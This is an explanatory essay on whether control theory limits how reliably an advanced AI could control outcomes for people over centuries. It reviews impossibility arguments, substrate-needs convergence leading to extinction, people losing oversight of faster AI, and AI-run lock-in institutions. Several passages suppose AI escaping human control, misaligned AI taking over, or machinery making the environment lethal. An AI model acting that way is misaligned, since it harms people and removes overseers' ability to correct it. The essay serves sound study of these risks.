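# Limits of control theory for advanced AI: whether any agent can reliably control outcomes for another over time

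## What it means to control outcomes on someone else's behalf

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to make a system behave in a desired way by measuring it and acting on it. Engineers use it to fly aircraft, run chemical plants and hold cars at a steady speed. Control theorists have also proved that there are things no controller can do, however clever its design. Some writers on artificial intelligence think these limits matter for an advanced AI asked to look after people's interests for decades or centuries in a changing world. The limits might mean that the AI must eventually fail those people, or only that it will do the job imperfectly, as every thermostat does. The answer depends largely on what "control" means, and people in this debate use the word for several different things.

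### The feedback loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an office that someone wants to keep within 2°C of 20°C. A sensor measures the temperature, a thermostat compares the reading with 20°C, and a heater acts on the difference. The sensor then measures again, capturing the effects of the heater and anything else that changed the temperature in the meantime, and the cycle repeats. In control theory, the thermostat is the controller and the room is the controlled system, which engineers call "the plant". The 20°C target is the reference value, the condition the controller is meant to bring about or hold. An open window or a cold night is a disturbance, an influence on the system that does not come from the controller.

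Choosing actions from measurements of this kind is called feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, puts the cycle of sensing, computation and actuation (acting on the system) at the centre of the subject. *Introduction to Control* (Bernhardsson, 2020) describes the alternative, which is to make a plan and execute it. A heater on a timer works like that. It gives out the same heat on a mild day as on a freezing one because it doesn't respond to the room's temperature. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), who apply mid-twentieth-century ideas about control to AI agents in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, note that without feedback, errors accumulate without limit unless the system happens to settle down by itself. People depend on feedback too. Dennett (2019) points out that the pilot of a remote-controlled drone needs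 current information about what each push of the joystick has done.

The simplest feedback rule makes the action proportional to the error. Wang and colleagues write it as u = K(r − y), where r is the reference value, y is the measurement, u is the action and K sets how strongly the controller responds. Suppose the heater gives 500 watts for every degree the room is below 20°C, the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the street, and the street is at 0°C. Heat in and heat out then balance at about 16.7°C. The loop keeps the room far warmer than the street but still misses the 2°C band. The standard repair, which FBSwiki also describes, is to add a second term that sums the error over time and keeps raising the heat until no error remains. That won't help if the heater is too small. Holding the room at 20°C takes 2,000 watts, and a heater that tops out at 1,500 can only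 warm it to 15°C, whatever rule controls it.

### A town's water supply

Suppose an AI runs a small town's water supply. It can draw from a river into a reservoir, pump from wells, and set how much water the irrigation canals carry to the farms. The town council has asked it to keep the reservoir 70 per cent full, give or take ten percentage points. This is the same control problem as a toilet cistern, on a larger scale. The teaching notes *Introduction to Feedback Control Systems* open with the cistern, where the preset height of the water is the command, the outflow is the disturbance, and the inflow is what the controller can adjust. The town's disturbances are dry weather, burst mains, and evenings when everyone waters their garden. The AI copes with all of these, and the reservoir level barely moves.

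Besides the reservoir's level, residents care about the quality of the groundwater, farm incomes, and having a say in how the town shares its water, but nobody gave the AI a reference value for any of these. It can keep the reservoir gauge at 70 throughout a dry summer by pumping the wells harder and cutting the flow to the canals, both of which it can do overnight without a meeting. The extra pumping may draw salty water into the aquifer (the water-bearing rock under the town), and the reduced flow costs the farmers a harvest.

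The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the system will develop. For the reservoir alone, the volume of water is nearly enough. Groundwater needs a longer list, because fertiliser spread years ago may still be moving through the soil towards the wells. For farm incomes, the list would have to include debts, crop prices and what each family plans to do when the parents retire, and it isn't obvious where it would end. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses the broadest definition, in which a state is the condition of the universe. In practice, an engineer picks a short list and hopes that the quantities left out have little effect.

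A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. FBSwiki's *State Feedback* calls this reachability, and explains that in a system without it, some quantities stay in a fixed relationship to each other. Suppose an AI controls a single gate that feeds the canals of two farms. It can give both farms more water or both less, but it can't give one more and the other less. Engineers have an exact mathematical test for controllability in simple models. Even if a system is controllable, there may be no input that keeps it in the desired state once it gets there.

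A system is observable if its measurements are enough to work out its state. FBSwiki's *Output Feedback* starts from the ordinary situation, in which sensors measure only a few of the quantities that matter and the controller has to estimate the rest. Often it can. For example, the AI can infer how much water the town loses to leaks from the reservoir level, the inflow and the household meters. But a patch of polluted water drifting between two test wells changes no reading until it reaches one of them, so the AI can't find it earlier by doing more computation on the existing readings. The AI can also easily observe some outcomes it can't change, such as a drought, and affect others it can't observe, such as when it steadily spoils a part of the aquifer that nobody samples.

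According to FBSwiki, stability means that limited disturbances produce limited errors. For example, the reservoir drops a few points after a hot week and then recovers. But a steady reservoir level is not evidence that the aquifer is steady. Rock that has lost too much water can compact, and rain does not restore the lost storage space. Brcic and Yampolskiy call a state like this catastrophic, meaning that no return from it to the desired states is possible.

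### Whose desired states?

Brcic and Yampolskiy also define control, and Remmelt later adopted their definition almost word for word in *Limits to Control*. System A controls system B if A "can influence system B to achieve A's desired subset of state space". The desired subset is the set of acceptable conditions. For the reservoir, it includes every condition with the level between 60 and 80 per cent, so the AI doesn't have to achieve one exact condition.

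However, the desired subset in this definition is A's own. The definition involves only two parties, while the town has the AI, the water system and the residents. An AI could have complete control of the water in this sense while serving nobody, or while following an outdated council order. To act on the residents' behalf, it must also steer towards conditions they would accept.

The AI can arrive at those conditions in different ways. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The same types apply to the reservoir. Under explicit control, the AI takes the order to hold 70 per cent literally. Under implicit control, it adds common sense and doesn't cut off the hospital's water to reach that level. Under aligned control, it works towards what the council intended, presumably enough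 water to last until autumn. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the residents in the long run and acts on that. Obedience doesn't guarantee safety because, as Brcic and Yampolskiy point out, people often make unsafe choices. But residents also wanted a say, and the further the AI moves towards delegated control, the less the council's order determines what happens.

### Three loops

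Arguments about AI and control often slide between three different feedback loops.

In one loop, people direct the AI. The council watches what the AI does, complains, changes its instructions, and switches it off if necessary. This is what most writers mean by the "control problem". Yampolskiy quotes a control engineer, Chong, who describes it as a problem of "controlling controllers" and thinks it is not so different in principle from textbook control problems. Chin and colleagues observe that writing on loss of control mostly concerns failures of this loop, in which people can no longer constrain the AI. Much less of it covers losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Many writers imply that the first kind of loss leads to the second without explaining how.

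In another loop, the AI controls things in the world on people's behalf. It measures and acts on the reservoir, the wells and perhaps the farms. This report's question, whether any agent can reliably control outcomes for another over time, is about this loop.

Another case is an AI that directs its own later versions. A controller that has to last a century will not be running the same software at the end. Yampolskiy cites Gans, who argues that an AI which switches on a more powerful AI could face the same kind of control problem that people face with the first AI. One definition of the control problem that Yampolskiy collects requires an AI to try to do what people want and to build any successors well. Wang and colleagues describe the general form, a regulator that acts on other regulators. It uses a controller's performance record to choose a new control rule for that controller.

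We can infer little about the other loops from success in one. The council could have a perfect off switch and use it only after the aquifer had turned salty. An AI that no one could switch off might look after the water, the farms and the groundwater very well for a long time. But the loops do affect each other in some cases. People's ability to direct the AI matters when its goals leave something out or when what the residents want changes, because the AI would normally find out through correction from the council. The AI's control over its successors matters once the period is long enough for it to have successors.

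### Local and comprehensive control

Local control means keeping a limited set of specified variables within specified bounds under specified conditions, such as keeping a reservoir between 60 and 80 per cent full in any drought no worse than the worst on record. Comprehensive control means keeping every outcome that matters to the people served within acceptable bounds.

The council can't get from the first to the second by adding groundwater, incomes and so on to the list, because the list has no natural end. In year fifteen the residents may find that they also care about the herons on the reservoir, which nobody thought to mention. Giving residents a say is harder still, because the AI can't do that by managing water well. Residents have a say only if their decisions change what the AI does, even when the AI's own plan was better.

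We can therefore infer little about comprehensive control from evidence about local control, or the reverse. Thermostats have worked well for a century, but this doesn't show that any system could look after all of a town's interests, and a proof that no system could do so wouldn't show that the town's reservoir will run dry. Yampolskiy accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable and that partial control of more capable systems may be possible in some situations. He also thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases, which is a separate claim and harder to establish.

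Some proposals fall in between. Remmelt's minimum standard of safety requires that the conditions an AI's operations create in its surroundings stay within the range humans need to survive. This standard demands much less than comprehensive control, but it can still be very hard to meet because it applies everywhere and covers side effects of the AI's own machinery as well as anything the AI meant to do.

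### What "reliably" leaves open

Control requires more than influence. The AI influences farm incomes whenever it changes the flow in a canal, but the weather influences them too. To control an outcome, the AI must be able to steer it into the desired set, and the outcome must depend on its doing so. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude foregone conclusions, such as the sunrise, because these happen whatever the agent does. They also exclude lucky successes, such as winning a lottery.

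A guarantee of control is a valid argument, made in advance, that the chance of leaving the desired set stays below some figure. The AI might keep the town supplied for fifty years even though no one could have proved beforehand that it would, so a proof that no guarantee is possible doesn't show that control will fail. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits of deduction rule out guarantees of 100 per cent security, but this doesn't rule out a guarantee of 99.9 per cent. Yampolskiy regards anything short of 100 per cent as insufficient where human survival is at stake. No dam or vaccine has ever met that standard, and a town that insisted on it would have no water supply.

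Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what "reliably" means. That is reasonable for a general definition, but the question "can an AI reliably control outcomes?" has no answer until someone specifies a probability, a set of outcomes and a time period.

The right measure of probability depends on what is being controlled. One of their examples is equipment that works within its specified conditions 95 per cent of the time. For the reservoir, this standard would permit about 18 days a year outside the band, which the town could probably tolerate. For the aquifer, where a single bad spell may do permanent damage, the figure that matters is the chance of never crossing the line.

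Adding an outcome to the set the AI must control can lower the chance that all of them hold but never raise it. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of keeping each of ten outcomes within bounds this year, and failures are independent, it has about a 90 per cent chance of keeping all ten within bounds. With a hundred outcomes, the chance falls to about 37 per cent. Real failures tend to occur together, as in a drought, so these figures are only illustrative.

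Whether an AI can reliably control outcomes can depend on the period. Remmelt defines "long term" as perpetuity in theory and hundreds of years in practice. If the chance of an irreversible failure is 1 in 100,000 every year and never falls, failure is certain over an unlimited future. But over 300 years, the AI has a 99.7 per cent chance of avoiding it, which most people would call reliable.

There are three broad views on whether any agent can reliably control outcomes for another over time. One is that no agent, however capable, can keep control of all relevant outcomes over the long run; Remmelt describes a field of research that aims to prove results of this kind. Another is that a capable enough agent could keep control for a very long time, despite the known limits. The third is that an AI should secure only certain limited conditions and leave the rest to people. These views disagree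 about which outcomes a controller can reach and observe, and how much instability and uncertainty limit even a very good one. They also differ on what happens to outcomes that the controller's goals leave out, whether control weakens over time, and whether any agent can keep up with the interests of people who keep changing their minds.

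## The view that control of all relevant outcomes cannot be kept

Forrest Landry, Remmelt Ellen and Roman Yampolskiy think no one will ever control an advanced AI well enough to keep people safe over the long run. Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, worked out most of the argument below. Ellen, who wrote *Limits to Control*, learned it from Landry and has tried to put it into plainer language. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. All three worry that people will lose the power to direct AI. Landry and Ellen also argue that even an AI whose goal was to protect people would fail, because it couldn't control enough of the effects of its own existence.

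### What kind of AI the argument is about

Ellen's claim concerns "self-sufficient learning machinery", by which he means artificial parts that learn from the world and can run, repair and replace themselves without help from people. A company that had automated everything from mining to final assembly would count. Ellen didn't think GPT-4 counted, although he no longer considered it narrow AI. The town's water AI doesn't count as long as people make its pumps and chips, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to fail. It would count if it took over the factories that make those parts.

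Landry and Ellen use a minimum standard of safety, human survival. If they are right that even this can't be secured, comprehensive control is also impossible. But control could be less than comprehensive for centuries without anyone dying as a result.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy starts by placing the burden of proof on those who think AI can be controlled. Computer scientists usually check that a problem isn't of a kind known to be unsolvable before they spend money on it. In 2021 he wrote that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the AI control problem is solvable. This is a fair complaint about research priorities, but it is weak evidence that no solution exists, because engineers built aeroplanes and moon rockets without first proving that they could.

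Yampolskiy also argues that each kind of control he distinguishes fails. An AI under explicit control can't carry out the order "disobey", because obeying it would mean disobeying it. So no AI can satisfy every order that people could state. This limit matters very little to the town, since the council has no need to give paradoxical orders.

Yampolskiy's objection to delegated control is more serious. An AI that decides for itself what is best for the residents may keep them safe, but it leaves them with no more authority than well-cared-for children. If the residents keep the final word, they can order something disastrous. Yampolskiy concludes that people can have protection or authority, but not both. The town could still compromise by letting the AI refuse any order to poison the reservoir while the residents keep control of every other decision. They would give up a little authority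 for a lot of protection. Whether that is good enough depends on what they value.

Some arguments of this type rely heavily on a demanding definition of control. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that "complete control" of AI, defined as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements, is unattainable. By that definition, nobody has complete control of a good chess program, even though its owner can count on it to play legally, because the owner can't predict its moves.

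### Five steps, and a limit at each

In his own argument, Ellen breaks control down into five steps that a controller has to keep repeating, and suggests a limit at each.

The AI first has to sense its surroundings and its own hardware. Its sensors are only in particular places, but its effects spread everywhere. The sensors also lose detail when they turn what they detect into data. Some changes too small to measure grow into large ones, as in chaotic systems.

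The AI then has to model what it has sensed. The world is more complicated than any model that fits inside the machinery, a point Ellen connects with the "good regulator" theorem about controllers and their models. The model also has to cover the AI itself. If the AI will learn something new from next year's drought, it can't include the resulting code in this year's model.

Next, it has to simulate what would happen if it acted. For some processes, the only way to find out the result is to go through every step, so the simulation may take as long as the process.

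The AI has to compare the simulated effects with its reference values, so it must decide which effects count and how to weigh them. Ellen likens this to the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of objects that will fit in a bag. No one knows a fast method that always finds the best set. Another question is where the reference values come from when farmers and households want different things.

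Finally, it has to correct whatever has gone wrong. Corrections take time to arrive, and they act at particular places, while the effects they target may have spread across a continent. Each correction also has side effects, which become new inputs to the AI.

According to Ellen, dozens of published impossibility results seem to apply to one or more of these steps. But he presents most of the limits as questions for academics, such as how much information sensors lose, and doesn't measure the answers. Some of the limits are also milder than they sound. For example, fast methods for the knapsack problem can get within 1 per cent of the best answer, which would be good enough for a town allocating its water.

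Ellen adds that the gaps compound from step to step. If each step handled 90 per cent of the dangerous effects, and the failures were independent, all five together would handle about 59 per cent. That figure is for a single pass, but a feedback loop repeats, so an effect that the AI misses in March may show up clearly in June. Repetition helps only if the effect becomes visible while the AI can still undo it, so irreversible damage is central to Ellen's case.

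Ellen also denies that an AI could overcome these limits by growing. Tracking the tiny physical side effects of one circuit takes many circuits, and those have side effects too. He thinks the number of possible interactions grows at least exponentially as the AI adds components. That is true if we count every combination of components, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of components. Either way, an AI that had to track everything would fall further behind as it grew.

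But most controllers don't need to track everything. A thermostat regulates the combined effect of an office's air molecules, its temperature, without tracking each molecule. *Out of Control* (2025), which argues for using control theory to align AI, similarly answers critics who think AI is too complex for this by saying that control theory has tools for handling uncertainty and doesn't require a fully specified system. In model predictive control, for example, the controller uses an approximate model to plan a short way ahead, takes the first step, measures again and makes a new plan. Ellen accepts that engineering methods work where conditions are stable and it is clear what needs protecting, but he doubts that anyone could say this of machinery that keeps learning to do new things.

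### How much control is enough

Ellen agrees that every method of control is incomplete. Chin and colleagues also accept that no system can counter every variation in its environment. This point is connected with requisite variety, the idea that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Ellen therefore asks whether the degree of control that is possible is at least as great as the degree that is necessary.

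He thinks a self-sufficient AI could not keep control of all relevant outcomes. The signals it uses for control would be a tiny fraction of all the physical signals passing between its parts and the world, and he expects it to control a smaller fraction of its own effects as it grows.

The fraction of effects controlled is a poor guide to safety, however. The water AI controls a few pumps and gates and almost nothing else in the valley, and that is enough to keep the reservoir between 60 and 80 per cent full. But an AI could control 99.9 per cent of its effects and still kill everyone if the rest included a sufficiently toxic gas. To make the comparison, we would need to know how many of the uncontrolled effects are dangerous, how quickly they build up, and how many become visible in time. Ellen gives no figures for either side of the comparison.

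He illustrates the difference between the two degrees of control with the aeroplane. Suppose the Wright brothers had asked how to keep their invention safe. As flight engineers, they could have adjusted the wings and tested whether the risk of a crash was below an acceptable level. They couldn't have guaranteed that aeroplanes would be safe for society as people went on building and modifying them. They couldn't have predicted from what they knew that one would drop a nuclear bomb. In the terms used earlier, they could have had local control of flight without comprehensive control of aviation's effects on the world.

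The example shows well that a builder can't foresee everything, but it is a weaker guide to what happens afterwards. An aeroplane doesn't monitor its effects on society, and the Wright brothers had no power over what air forces did decades later. A capable AI might watch the consequences of its actions for a century and keep responding to them. People have also regulated aviation as they discovered its dangers. Ellen recognises that people have this check on aeroplanes because they make them and can choose designs that suit human needs, but he thinks it would disappear once machinery produced its own parts.

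### Uncontainability

Landry and Ellen make two claims about self-sufficient AI that are easy to run together. The weaker one, uncontainability, is that no sound statistical guarantee can keep the long-run risk of human extinction from such an AI below an acceptable level. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A self-sufficient AI affects the world through everything its parts physically do, including effects it never chose. (Empirical.)
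2. Keeping those effects within safe limits requires feedback that detects and corrects them. (Ellen treats this as a principle of control, but some critics dispute it.)
3. Feedback can detect and correct only some of the effects. (Empirical, with support from theorems about idealised systems.)
4. Over decades or centuries, some of the remaining effects could make conditions lethal to people. (Empirical.)
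5. Therefore, no valid guarantee can keep the chance of this below an acceptable figure. (Conclusion.)

Some alignment researchers reject the claim that feedback is necessary. They imagine an AI that gets one chance to act and uses it to design a successor robust enough to pursue a precisely specified goal until the end of the universe. Ellen replies that the successor would still be a physical machine in a world more complicated than its model of it, so it would have to keep detecting and correcting its own errors. He seems right, because without feedback the designer would have to foresee every disturbance, just as someone setting a heater on a timer would have to foresee every cold night.

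The conclusion still doesn't follow from the premises. Engineers routinely estimate a dam's chance of failure without tracking every crack in it, so incomplete detection doesn't rule out a bound on risk. But they need evidence from similar dams, and Ellen has a better point here, because nobody can build self-sufficient AIs on a thousand Earths and count how many survive. It is very plausible, then, that no one could give a valid guarantee today, but Ellen needs a proof for his stronger claim that no one could ever give one by any means.

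Ellen thinks being unable to contain such an AI would be reason enough never to build it. But people also can't guarantee that governments with nuclear weapons will keep the risk of extinction acceptably low for centuries. The same objection applies to every option without a guarantee, so a decision would still depend on the size of each risk.

Another reply is that an AI aligned well enough would notice the danger and prevent it, by shutting down itself and all other AIs if necessary. Ellen answers that this assumes the AI could do what he says it couldn't. That isn't quite fair, because to decide to stop, the AI would only need to follow the general argument, as Ellen has, not track every side effect. But an AI that shut itself down would no longer be looking after anyone, so those who make this reply have a way to avoid extinction but concede that the AI can't control outcomes for people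 over the long run.

### Substrate-needs convergence

The stronger claim is that self-sufficient AI would eventually make human extinction certain. Ellen calls the process behind it substrate-needs convergence, the substrate being the physical material the machinery is made of. It is different from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, in which an AI deliberately seeks resources because they would help with almost any goal. Here, the AI doesn't have to want anything dangerous. The argument has six steps:

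1. Physical parts wear out, so a self-sufficient AI must keep producing replacements. (Empirical.)
2. The parts and their code vary over time, and so do their effects on their surroundings. (Empirical.)
3. Parts whose effects happen to help them last or get copied will become more common. (This follows if the differences persist from one generation of parts to the next.)
4. The conditions that favour machine parts include extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals, and little oxygen or water, which people can't survive. (Empirical.)
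5. The AI can't control enough of these effects to stop the process. (Empirical, and the premise that critics dispute most.)
6. Therefore, the AI will eventually make the environment lethal to people. (Conclusion.)

Suppose the water AI now makes its own pumps, using two types of seal. One type sheds a chemical that keeps algae from clogging the pump but also slightly poisons the water. Pumps with this seal last longer, so the maintenance software orders more of them. After twenty years, these pumps are everywhere, although nobody decided to poison the water. Ellen gives a similar example of small dinosaurs whose hair-like forelimb growths became feathers for gliding, though the dinosaurs had no plan to fly.

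He also compares the process to toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats less afraid of cats, so that cats eat them and become its next host. The rat's far greater capability doesn't protect it. Ellen notes that the comparison is flawed because new variants of code wouldn't have to harm the AI to spread through it. In evolutionary terms, he says, people would be the parasites, since they would be holding the machinery back for their own benefit.

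Landry estimates that this selection would wipe out the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Life took billions of years to produce a species capable of causing a mass extinction, but he and Ellen expect machinery to be much faster because it would start with working parts, copy code almost perfectly, and reproduce hardware in days or months.

#### Could design hold selection back?

The obvious reply is that the AI could test the water, find the chemical and ban the seal. Alignment researchers hope to give AI traits that evolution wouldn't have, which could include a strong aversion to pollution. A critic of Ellen's suggested that an AI could keep such a trait for geological ages with many independent safeguards, because it would lose the trait only if they all failed at once.

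Ellen answers that redundant safeguards work in aircraft software because engineers know what they are guarding against, but machinery that learns will come to work in ways its original safeguards weren't built for. In the seal example, the AI can ban the chemicals it tests for, while selection acts on every chemical that affects how long a pump lasts. He believes selection will always act on more factors than control does.

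However, selection needs more than a large number of effects. A harmful variant has to arise, persist when the part is copied, and outcompete the alternatives before anyone removes it. A designer can interfere with each of these steps. For example, the AI could make all its pumps from one stored design and refuse to reorder any part just because it lasted longest. Bodies face a similar problem, since a cell that multiplies without restraint leaves more copies of itself. Bowhead whales keep this in check for up to two centuries, though imperfectly, since animals do get cancer. Ellen would say that perfect hardware copies are impossible and that an AI that stopped changing couldn't adapt. He may be right that some selection would always remain, but he hasn't shown that it would always overcome the designer's controls, which his argument requires.

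#### Dangerous incentives that people have resisted

The same critic suggested that an AI civilisation might have a taboo against exploiting the Earth, similar to the Hindu taboo against eating cattle. India's Hindu majority has declined to eat them for a very long time, even though doing so would be easy and useful.

Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in human evolution, and that cows can easily live alongside people because they need almost the same environment. He added that people in India do slaughter and export some cattle, and that an equivalent lapse by machines could be fatal. He thinks restraint among machines would have to be close to 100 per cent.

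Dismissing 4,000 years as too short is compatible with Landry's expectation of disaster within 500 if the number of generations matters more than the number of years. At 25 years each, 4,000 years is 160 human generations, while machine parts replaced every three months would go through 2,000 generations in 500 years. The demand for near-perfect restraint is harder to defend, because it assumes that a few machines that broke the taboo could grow unchecked even though all the others would have a reason and the means to stop them.

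For similar reasons, Ellen doesn't think it would help if the machines moved into space, where there is plenty of room. A population of machines doesn't make decisions as a single agent, so some would leave and others would stay. This worry is reasonable if the AI is a loose population of competing parts, but much weaker if one well-coordinated AI can control its parts. Whether it could is the point in dispute.

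#### Practical difficulty and logical impossibility

Critics also object to calling the problem logically unsolvable, because we can describe a simple world in which an AI has few parts, sees everything and controls itself perfectly. Whether an AI could control itself perfectly in our world depends on facts about physics, ecology and engineering, so Landry and Ellen could show at most that this is impossible here. Ellen replied that practical impossibility would also justify doing everything possible to restrict AI development.

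That may well be true, but a practical argument, unlike a logical contradiction, would not settle the matter for all future designs. He needs to estimate how fast harmful variants spread, how often the AI catches them and what happens to the rest, and better engineering could change all of these.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

Ellen has called long-term safe AI "the perpetual motion machine of our time". In 2024 Yampolskiy made the same comparison, saying AI developers are in effect promising a perpetual safety device, which would guarantee every new version of a system is as safe as the last.

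A perpetual motion machine runs down because it loses energy to its surroundings, and no design can return all of it. Ellen compares this to a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world. Such a machine keeps running but gradually loses its tendency to work as its makers intended, and he thinks no built-in control mechanism can fully restore that tendency. In both cases, inventors keep proposing new designs when they should ask whether any design could work.

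The comparison with perpetual motion machines is a good reason to look for impossibility proofs, but it falls well short of showing that AI control is impossible. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking inside because, in every design, energy is conserved and heat can't be turned entirely into work in a repeating cycle. Nobody has identified a quantity in AI systems that measures "working as intended" and must always decrease.

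A controller can also draw on its surroundings. A refrigerator stays cold in a warm kitchen as long as it has electricity, and an AI could likewise use outside energy and new measurements to repair itself. The repairs might not be good enough, but the second law of thermodynamics doesn't rule them out.

Ellen admits that his perpetual learning machine is an idealisation, since no real machine would run for ever. He argues that the longer the AI has to stay safe, the more the problem resembles perpetual control. But a clock that runs for 300 or even 3,000 years isn't a perpetual motion machine, and keeping an AI safe for a long but finite time isn't perpetual control either.

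*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), a preprint, claims that useful universal approximators must contain "mathematically dense" catastrophic failures. Universal approximators are systems, such as large enough neural networks, that can represent any continuous function as closely as one likes. According to the preprint, these failures limit alignment in the way that the second law of thermodynamics limits perpetual motion.

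Even if the theorem is correct, it wouldn't prove that AI can't be contained. The fact that a network could represent a disastrous function doesn't mean that a particular trained network does. A set can also be "dense" in the mathematical sense and still be rare. Fractions are dense on the number line, because there is one between any two numbers, but a number picked at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being a fraction. The preprint lists statistical safety, backed by monitoring, as a remaining option, whereas Landry and Ellen deny that any valid statistical guarantee is possible.

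### What has been proved

Landry has set out his reasoning in precise language of his own and in computer programs, but not in standard mathematics. Ellen has said that he never claimed to have a mathematical proof. Outsiders have found Landry's work hard to check. One reader complained that understanding it would require reading a 517-page book of metaphysics that gives words such as "proof" and "theorem" unusual meanings. Ellen replies that important impossibility results have often taken years to be accepted, and that Gödel had to invent new methods for his.

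Ellen later recruited mathematicians to turn the argument into a theorem that others could check, and acknowledged at the time that no one had yet written one. Anders Sandberg, who has researched long-term risks, joined the effort after discussing the idea with Landry's side for eight hours.

Their model treats the AI as a function that turns inputs into outputs. Two of its main features are the function's "hashiness", or how thoroughly it mixes information, and how hard the safe outputs are to hit. In a very hashy function, changing a single digit of the input changes the output unpredictably, so nobody can steer the output by adjusting the input gradually. If the function is perfectly hashy and one output in a million is safe, the controller needs about a million tries on average to find a safe one. If one in 2¹⁰⁰ is safe, it needs about 10³⁰ tries, too many to be practical.

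This would be a useful way to state the argument exactly. Whether a theorem about it applied to real AI would depend on how hashy the world is, meaning how unpredictably outcomes change when an action changes slightly. Much of the world isn't hashy. For example, opening a gate further sends more water down the canal, and the AI can rely on this without searching through a million settings. Weather is much hashier, and societies probably fall somewhere in between. Researchers would have to measure how hashy the world is, because a proof about functions can't establish it.

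In June 2025, researchers met for three days at the University of Louisville to work on these questions. The announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), lists talks by Landry and by Sandberg, who was to ask of the theoretical limits, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Thibaud Veron, one of the workshop's organisers, was to present toy models of control. The suggested reading included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron, but no published version appears to be available as of October 2026. When Remmelt revised his summary of the field in July 2025, he still described impossibility theorems as something researchers were aiming to discover and verify.

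In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, gave a clear standard for a proof that control can't be kept. He suggested it might show that an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping its total chance of failure knowably low. Researchers have proved many narrower limits on prediction, computation and control, but Landry and Ellen's project hasn't published a theorem that connects those limits to this conclusion. The stronger claim about extinction would need a further proof.

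### When people are the controllers

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025) makes the related claim that people could not keep meaningful control of superintelligent AI. For Aguirre, control is meaningful only if people can understand the AI, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. He argues that people would lose these powers because they would be up against an AI faster and more capable than they are, and because competition pushes companies to hand over more and more decisions to AI. He argues that even a well-aligned AI would be too fast and too complex for people to control meaningfully.

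Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. A year of the company's business would feel to the executive like about a week, so most decisions would be made before the executive heard about them. Aguirre allows that people might in theory develop a controlled superintelligence by using formally verified systems, whose properties are proven mathematically, and by expanding its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require an almost complete reversal of current practice.

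An AI might still be able to control things on people's behalf. A fast AI has an advantage over a slow reservoir, which isn't an adversary. But the difference in speed would still matter whenever the AI needed to learn what people wanted, because it might make a year's worth of decisions before the council had finished discussing the first complaint. And if the AI ever had to supervise a successor fifty times faster than itself, it would be in the same position as the slow executive.

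## The view that a capable agent could keep control for a very long time

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run by AI could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the long-term future, such as the values of whoever holds power, stops being very uncertain. The AI it considers is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human but need not be superintelligent. The paper claims only that such an institution is technically feasible and says little about whether anyone would build one. Landry, by comparison, expects self-sufficient machinery to wipe out the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

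Holden Karnofsky had already suggested that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but he called his case for this "pretty hand-wavy" in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021). Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the missing detail.

### Correcting errors and removing their causes

An AI looking after something for a thousand years would need to notice each error while it could still correct it, and have the means to do so. It wouldn't need to predict the whole period, because feedback corrects errors as they appear. The fact that nobody can foresee the distant future is therefore weak evidence that nobody could control it.

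A powerful controller can also deal with disturbances at their source. Someone can mend a draughty window instead of turning up the heating every night, and the town's AI could replace the old water mains so that fewer burst. Requisite variety is easier to achieve when fewer kinds of disturbance remain.

William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to whole societies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks the main causes of past upheaval could weaken. Human rulers die and their successors want different things, but an AI needn't die. New inventions would rarely upset the balance of power in a society that had already discovered almost everything. Better forecasting would prevent many blunders, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies.

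Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If that's right, most of the extra stability would have to come from preventing wars, coups and revolutions.

### Storing the goal

Suppose the founders of an institution want an AI to enforce a constitution. In control terms, the constitution is the reference value, which the institution has to keep intact. A written text isn't enough, because the founders won't be there to explain how it applies to cases they never imagined. But they could spend months taking an AI through borderline cases until it understood what they meant, and then store the whole AI. Officials in later centuries could run a copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

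Digital data can be copied exactly. A computer can compare several copies and restore any digit that has changed. With enough redundancy, the chance of an uncorrected error becomes tiny. This works only if errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world and replace any it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

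Exact copying also leaves substrate-needs convergence less to work on, at least in the code.

### Keeping the AI loyal to the goal

A perfect record of the constitution is useless if the AIs that act on it have different goals. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the goals its designers intend. They think solving an easier version of this problem could be enough for their institution. Its AIs would need only human-level ability, and a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods to check them because it would have no competitors to keep up with.

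That second advantage comes late. A group racing to become dominant may have no time for slow methods, and it would then rely on the AI it used to win the race. The paper accepts that misaligned AI might take over before anyone solves the problem.

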